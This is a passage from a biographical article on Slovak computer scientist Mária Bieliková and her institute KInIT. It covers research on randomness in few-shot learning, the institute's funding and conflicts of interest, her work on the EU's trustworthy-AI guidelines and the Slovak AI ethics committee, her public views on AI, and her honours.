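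In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (ACM Computing Surveys, 2024), Pecher, Srba and Bieliková reviewed 415 papers on this problem. They covered fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, as well as prompting and in-context learning, in which the examples are included in the prompt. They sorted the research by whether it measures the effect of randomness, finds the cause, reduces it, or compares and reports results in a way that allows for it. They also identified seven open problems.

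Their main worry is that researchers mistake luck for progress. Suppose two methods are equally good and the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a researcher runs each once, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A gap of more than four points will appear in about a third of such comparisons, and the researcher may publish the lucky method as an improvement. If the researcher averages ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.3 points and a gap that large becomes very rare.

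Running everything ten times does not show which source of randomness matters, though. In a second 2024 paper, the same three authors varied one source at a time while evening out the effects of the others. They found that researchers who ignore how these sources interact can blame the wrong one. For example, the effect of the order of examples depended on the number of classes, the number of examples per class and the wording of the prompt. This helps explain why earlier papers contradicted one another.

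A 2025 KInIT paper measured how many labelled examples a small specialised model needs to match a large general one. A company that wants to sort its customers' emails, for example, can ask a general model or train a small one on emails it has labelled. Across eight models and eight tasks, the small models needed about 100 examples on average, or 200 to 300 after allowing for variation between runs. One person can label that many emails in a day or two. General models have improved since these tests, so the number is probably higher now, but the same method can still be used to find it. Bieliková's 2026 publications on parameter-efficient fine-tuning continue this interest in adapting models with limited resources.

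### Dependence on sponsors and grants

Acquaintances abroad have told Bieliková that nobody can build such an institute without government support. She replies that it works in Slovakia because private companies decided to help. That was true for the first two years, but the table shows that public money, most of it European, has since become the larger source of funding.

The share of public money is higher than the 58.7% from grants, because the industry income includes work under Hopero, a European Digital Innovation Hub that KInIT coordinates. The European Commission pays part of the cost of Hopero's services to companies. Eleven of KInIT's 30 grants in 2025 came from Slovakia's Recovery and Resilience Plan, for which EU funding ends in 2026. Seven other projects finished in 2025. Staff costs make up 85.7% of spending, so KInIT will have to cut jobs if new grants do not replace the old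 ones, though lorAI gives it some protection until 2031.

KInIT used to aim for a balance between donations, grants and industry income, a goal stated in its reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2025 grants brought in more than the other two combined, and KInIT called this a "more mature and sustainable model". It is more sustainable than relying on donations from a few companies, but further from the balance KInIT wanted.

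Donations still matter more than their share of income suggests. They cover KInIT's costs until the EU reimburses them, often months later, and the part of some projects that a grant doesn't fund. Bieliková and Kompan would prefer regular state support. They point out that German federal and state governments pay 30% of the Fraunhofer institutes' budget, and that Bulgaria promised its new AI institute, INSAIT, $100 million over ten years. KInIT received a single grant from the Slovak education ministry in 2021, worth about 7% of its income.

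The sponsors also have influence that the income figures do not show. Four of the seven members of KInIT's board of trustees in 2025 came from the founding donors, and Marko of ESET chaired it. Bieliková and Kompan value these managers for their experience and for checking the institute's decisions. That is a good reason to have them on the board, but not to give them a majority. The risk is clearest in KInIT's ethics work. Its first ethical assessments of commercial products, in 2021, were for Innovatrics and Tatra banka, which were both funding the institute and had executives on its board by the following year. An outside assessor would have been more convincing, even if KInIT's team did the work well.

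### Bieliková's present post

Bieliková still runs the institute. KInIT's 2025 report, published in July 2026, lists her as Director General, and her KInIT staff page listed her as "Lead and Researcher" in September 2026. Her autumn 2026 speaker profile for the Slovak technology conference ITAPA also describes her as KInIT's head. She is an external collaborator of the Faculty of Information Technology at Brno University of Technology. In 2025, Branislav Pecher, the first author of the survey on randomness, became one of the first three students to complete the joint doctoral programme with Brno.

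## Advisory posts, public positions and honours, 2010 to 2026

### The EU's expert group on AI

Bieliková began advising on AI policy while she was still dean, as one of the 52 members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and chose its members from universities, companies and civil society through an open call. Bieliková still belonged to the group when FIIT dismissed her in January 2020. The group finished its work that July.

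Its best-known text is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system and overrule it
- technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, resists attacks and has a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and check the quality of what they use
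- transparency: people know that they are dealing with a machine, and someone can trace and explain its results
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to different users
- societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, democracy and energy use
- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress

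In June 2019 the group added 33 policy and investment recommendations. In July 2020 it released a self-assessment list that turned the seven requirements into questions a company can ask about its own product. The group had planned to deliver the list in early 2020, after organisations had tried a first version.

The seven requirements were voluntary. In the preamble to the AI Act of 2024, EU lawmakers cited them all and encouraged developers to use them when designing AI and writing codes of conduct. The preamble is not binding, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems cover many of the same subjects, including human oversight, robustness, data quality and transparency. These duties barely cover environmental well-being, which remains mostly voluntary.

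As soon as the guidelines came out, Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, called them lukewarm and deliberately vague in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. His task had been to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. By his account, members from industry objected to the term, and the published text mentions only "critical concerns". He also complained that the group had only four ethicists. Even so, he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

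One reply to Metzinger is that the guidelines were a first step towards law. *Regulation of AI is necessary for ethical reasons*, an article by the Czech ethics centre CETE-P, reports that a member of a Commission advisory group, almost certainly this one, told a workshop in Prague that the AI Act came out of a long process that began with the group's work. Two months after Metzinger's article, the expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. One of his two red lines therefore became law, but the other did not, because the Act exempts military AI. This does not refute his account of how industry changed the guidelines.

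Bieliková's contribution is hard to establish because the group published its reports jointly. KInIT lists her as a co-author of all three. According to AI HLEG's *Etické usmernenia pre dôveryhodnú umelú inteligenciu*, the Slovak text of the guidelines, the members support the general framework but do not necessarily agree with every statement, so her name on it does not show her position on the red lines. When she described the group to Haraj in late 2024, she talked about its mix of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, and said the women in it played an important role because they brought different perspectives. She did not identify any passage as hers.

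Bieliková also sat on the board of governors of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The board advises the centre's management and has a representative from each member state. Her biographies do not give the dates of her term. *Internal Members*, a list from the Czech research centre CEVAST, describes her as a professor at STU and a current member of the expert group but a former member of the board, so she had probably left the board by early 2020.

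### slovak.AI

Bieliková helped found slovak.AI, a research centre that later became AIslovakIA, according to SAPIE's *Maria Bieliková*. In October 2019, when she was still dean, the Slovak University of Technology (2019) proposed a non-profit AI centre, probably this one. The centre would connect universities with companies, organise debates and support joint projects, and the state and local governments could take part.

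Bieliková chaired the board of slovak.AI. On 6 March 2020, a week after a parliamentary election and while her colleagues at FIIT were on strike, slovak.AI's founders presented a manual for companies on introducing AI and called on the next government to support AI research. They also wanted to create an institute that would earn Slovakia recognition in Europe for AI. This was four months before Bieliková and Danko wrote their one-page plan for KInIT, and the founders of slovak.AI were still hoping for help from the state.

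### The Slovak ethics committee

Bieliková's main advisory post in Slovakia has been chair of the Permanent Committee for Ethics and Regulation of AI (CERAI). According to CMS's *AI Strategies in Slovakia*, a government action plan had planned for such a committee to deal with issues including liability for damage caused by AI. The Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatisation then set it up as an independent advisory body on the ethical, social and legal questions of AI. On 25 May 2021, its members approved their aims, which were to issue opinions, help prepare laws and advise organisations (CERAI, *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie*). In July 2022, the ministry announced one of the committee's projects, a public list of experts on AI ethics and regulation, according to Monitora's press digest (2022).

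The committee's most detailed work was on the draft AI Act. The draft banned manipulative AI systems that cause physical or psychological harm, and in an opinion of 29 March 2022, CERAI (2022) proposed extending the ban to systems that cause substantial economic harm or threaten fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law. The draft also had stricter rules for police systems that identify people's faces live than for those that search recordings later, and the committee wanted to remove this distinction. It also wanted to classify deepfake generators as high-risk and, eight months before ChatGPT came out, to make users disclose when a machine had written text that appeared to be written by a person.

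EU lawmakers agreed with only some of this. They kept the distinction between live and later identification, and they require people to label deepfakes but do not treat every deepfake generator as high-risk. They also require disclosure of machine-written text, but only when it informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. Many other bodies made similar proposals, so the overlap is not evidence that the Slovak committee influenced the law.

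By June 2023 the committee was meeting monthly and had turned to chatbots. CERAI's *Stance on the Ethical Questions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made 13 recommendations. It said companies should show a notice throughout a conversation that the user is talking to a machine, protect children and other vulnerable people, and fairly pay the workers who label their data. It also said they should tell regulators where their training data comes from, even if that is a trade secret. This would have been a strict rule, since OpenAI had just declined to publish this information for GPT-4.

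The committee also rejected the pause in training large models that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had proposed in an open letter that spring. It considered a ban ineffective and described media coverage of human extinction as a distraction from present harms. That is true only if attention to one risk comes at the expense of the other, but several of the committee's own proposals, such as independent audits and assessment before release, would help with both. The members adopted the text by a vote and did not name its authors, so it is not necessarily Bieliková's personal view.

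It is unclear whether CERAI still meets. In July 2025 the government approved the post of plenipotentiary for AI, an unpaid adviser who attends cabinet meetings on the subject. The Slovak government's *Štatút splnomocnenca vlády Slovenskej republiky pre umelú inteligenciu* (2025) gives the plenipotentiary tasks close to CERAI's, such as starting expert debate on the responsible use of AI, but does not mention the committee.

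In December 2025 the plenipotentiary, Radoslav Štefánek, and the ministry, MIRRI, published a national vision for AI, *Vízia AI pre Slovensko*. The document calls CERAI a key advisory body and proposes that it give opinions on national projects that depend on AI. Štefánek and the ministry planned to examine a stronger mandate for CERAI by the end of June 2026. The introduction opens with a quotation from Bieliková about how AI can suddenly enter many areas of life. The quotation comes from a 2025 book on AI, so it does not show that she helped write the vision.

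The government then set up a council for digital transformation and AI in April 2026. The Slovak government's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026) gives the council 42 voting members, including one from the universities and one from the Academy of Sciences. The plenipotentiary has a seat without a vote, and CERAI has no seat. A ministry's committee does not need one, but there are other signs of decline. KInIT's *Juraj Podrouzek* describes the head of the institute's ethics team as a past member of CERAI, although Bieliková's KInIT staff page still lists her as chair. The government has probably not abolished the committee, but it does not seem to rely on it much.

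### The AI Awards

KInIT has also used the seven requirements to judge products. Since 2024, KInIT and Hopero, the innovation hub it coordinates, have given the AI Awards for trustworthy AI to companies in Slovakia. CERAI co-organised the awards in 2025, but KInIT's *AI AWARDS 2026* (2026) does not list it as a co-organiser. Bieliková said the aim was to show that "trustworthiness is not a barrier to innovation".

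The first winner, from more than two dozen applicants, was AI:Dental, which interprets dental X-rays. TrollWall AI, which detects harmful comments on social networks, won in 2025, and DAITABLE won in 2026 with a chatbot for analysing industrial energy use. DAITABLE's language model writes the steps of an analysis, and another part of the system runs them on the data, so the user can check the result and the model never handles the raw data.

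Podroužek chairs the expert committee. The finalists in 2024 included Innovatrics, a founding donor of KInIT, and Gerulata, KInIT's partner on SlovakBERT. Neither won, but the conflict of interest is the same as when KInIT assesses the ethics of its donors' products.

### Consciousness, intelligence and understanding

Bieliková often speaks about AI in public. Two of her longer interviews are linked to ESET, which publishes WeLiveSecurity and whose foundation supported Beňo's (2024) article in *Slovak computer scientist*.

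In early 2025 Bieliková told WeLiveSecurity that AI had "a certain level of intelligence", meaning the ability to solve complex problems, but that it "lacks consciousness" because, given how it works, it cannot feel or use emotions in its tasks. She would not predict whether this would change. Researchers can test her claim about intelligence by giving a model problems to solve, but her claim about consciousness is harder to test because scientists do not agree on what produces it, and she did not say which missing part of AI's mechanism matters.

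In the same interview she said that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was "not quite there" with current technology. She knew of the high test scores OpenAI had just announced for its o3 model, but thought such models did not truly understand what they were doing. She took a similar view at the end of 2025 in KInIT's *Aký bol rok 2025 pre AI a čo nás čaká?* (2025), writing that agents "still mostly handle specific tasks" and that what people call reasoning in models is far from human reasoning.

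The remark about agents was out of date within a year. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results mean that any lack of understanding limits the models much less than Bieliková's remarks suggested. They do not settle whether the models understand anything, because she has not said what a model would have to do to show understanding.

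Her view that people understand large models poorly has held up better. "We still don't understand many of the features of large models," she said in her 2024 profile for the ESET Science Award. She explained that as models grow from millions to billions of parameters, they gain abilities, including some that nobody trained them for, and that researchers have trouble replicating results. She told Beňo in December 2024 that practice had "significantly overtaken science".

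Bieliková proposes spending at least as much on research into AI's effects on people as on the technology itself. She also wants researchers to study models using methods other than the standard tests their makers use. She argues that companies will not voluntarily fund enough of this research because it brings them no direct value, so the state must help. KInIT does this kind of work and would benefit from the money, but her argument is still sound because anyone can use published findings about a model's risks, whether or not they paid for them.

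### Disinformation and regulation

When Beňo asked Bieliková what the biggest threat from AI was, she named its use to cause harm directly or to influence people's opinions without their noticing. She said people once got their opinions from a few acquaintances, newspapers and television, but now take in far more from strangers than they can check, which she called "a ticking bomb". She blames the people who release and use AI systems, because she thinks the systems have no agenda of their own.

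Bieliková told Haraj that no algorithm can decide whether information is harmful, and she doubted that one could exist. Software can instead look for signs of credibility, such as who created a text, its history and whether it uses dubious techniques of argument, and leave the judgement to the reader. This advice is cautious, but it relies on readers having time to judge, and she herself says that they often do not, given the flood of opinions.

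Bieliková thinks AI is developing faster than society can understand its effects, but that slowing it down is impossible "without a paradigm shift", given how society works. She therefore favours limits on its use. She told WeLiveSecurity that countries forbid children to drink alcohol, yet adults let them talk to AI systems, which the children may trust as they would a human. Such limits can protect children from a chatbot, but they do little about dangers that arise before a system is released or from people who ignore the rules.

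Her view of European regulation became more critical. In December 2024, four months after the AI Act came into force, she told Beňo that users should come to expect trustworthiness as a matter of course, as they already expect ease of use. A year later, although she had co-written the 2019 guidelines, she wrote that regulation responds "only partially" and that nobody knows exactly how to apply the rules for trustworthy AI to large language models. She also became less optimistic in general. In late 2024 she had told Haraj that people were inherently good and that she was happy with how AI was going so far, though it was perhaps moving a little too fast. At the end of 2025 she did not dare to guess how much of people's humanity technology and "people with authoritarian tendencies" would take over.

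Bieliková took part in a panel on Slovakia's place in AI with a software architect from Red Hat, an official from the interior ministry and the president of the Academy of Sciences. ITAPA's *Fire Side Chat* reports the panel's shared view that the country was good at writing strategies but weak at carrying them out and at tolerating failure. The panel blamed low trust between universities, companies and the state. The ministry's vision describes similar problems, with each ministry buying AI separately and state data too disordered for machine learning.

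### Honours

Most of the honours Bieliková received before she founded KInIT were for teaching and research at STU. The university named her Professor of the Year in 2006 and 2009, and ALEF won a category of an e-learning competition in 2010. On her KInIT page, she writes that her most valuable awards are those her students received. The table lists her main honours from 2010, with a dash where her biographies give no details.

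| Year | Honour | Awarded by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Minister's prize | Slovak education minister | Internationally recognised research and work with young talent |
| 2016 | IT Personality of Slovakia | – | – |
| 2022 | Personality of International Cooperation | Slovak Scientist of the Year awards | Horizon Europe projects, founding KInIT and making Slovak AI research visible abroad |
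| 2024 | Order of Ľudovít Štúr, second class | President of Slovakia | – |
| 2024 | ESET Science Award, Outstanding Scientist in Slovakia | ESET Foundation | Research in AI and machine learning |

In her acceptance speech for the international cooperation award, Bieliková said that Jakub Šimko and Michal Kompan had played a significant role in winning the European projects (KInIT, *Personality of International Cooperation award for Mária Bieliková*).

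Bieliková's ESET Science Award was the first in the main category to go to a computer scientist. Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, presented it. ESET is one of KInIT's founding donors, but an international committee of scientists chose the winner, which makes favouritism less likely. The minister's prize and the IT Personality title are still clearer evidence of her standing, because she received both before KInIT existed.
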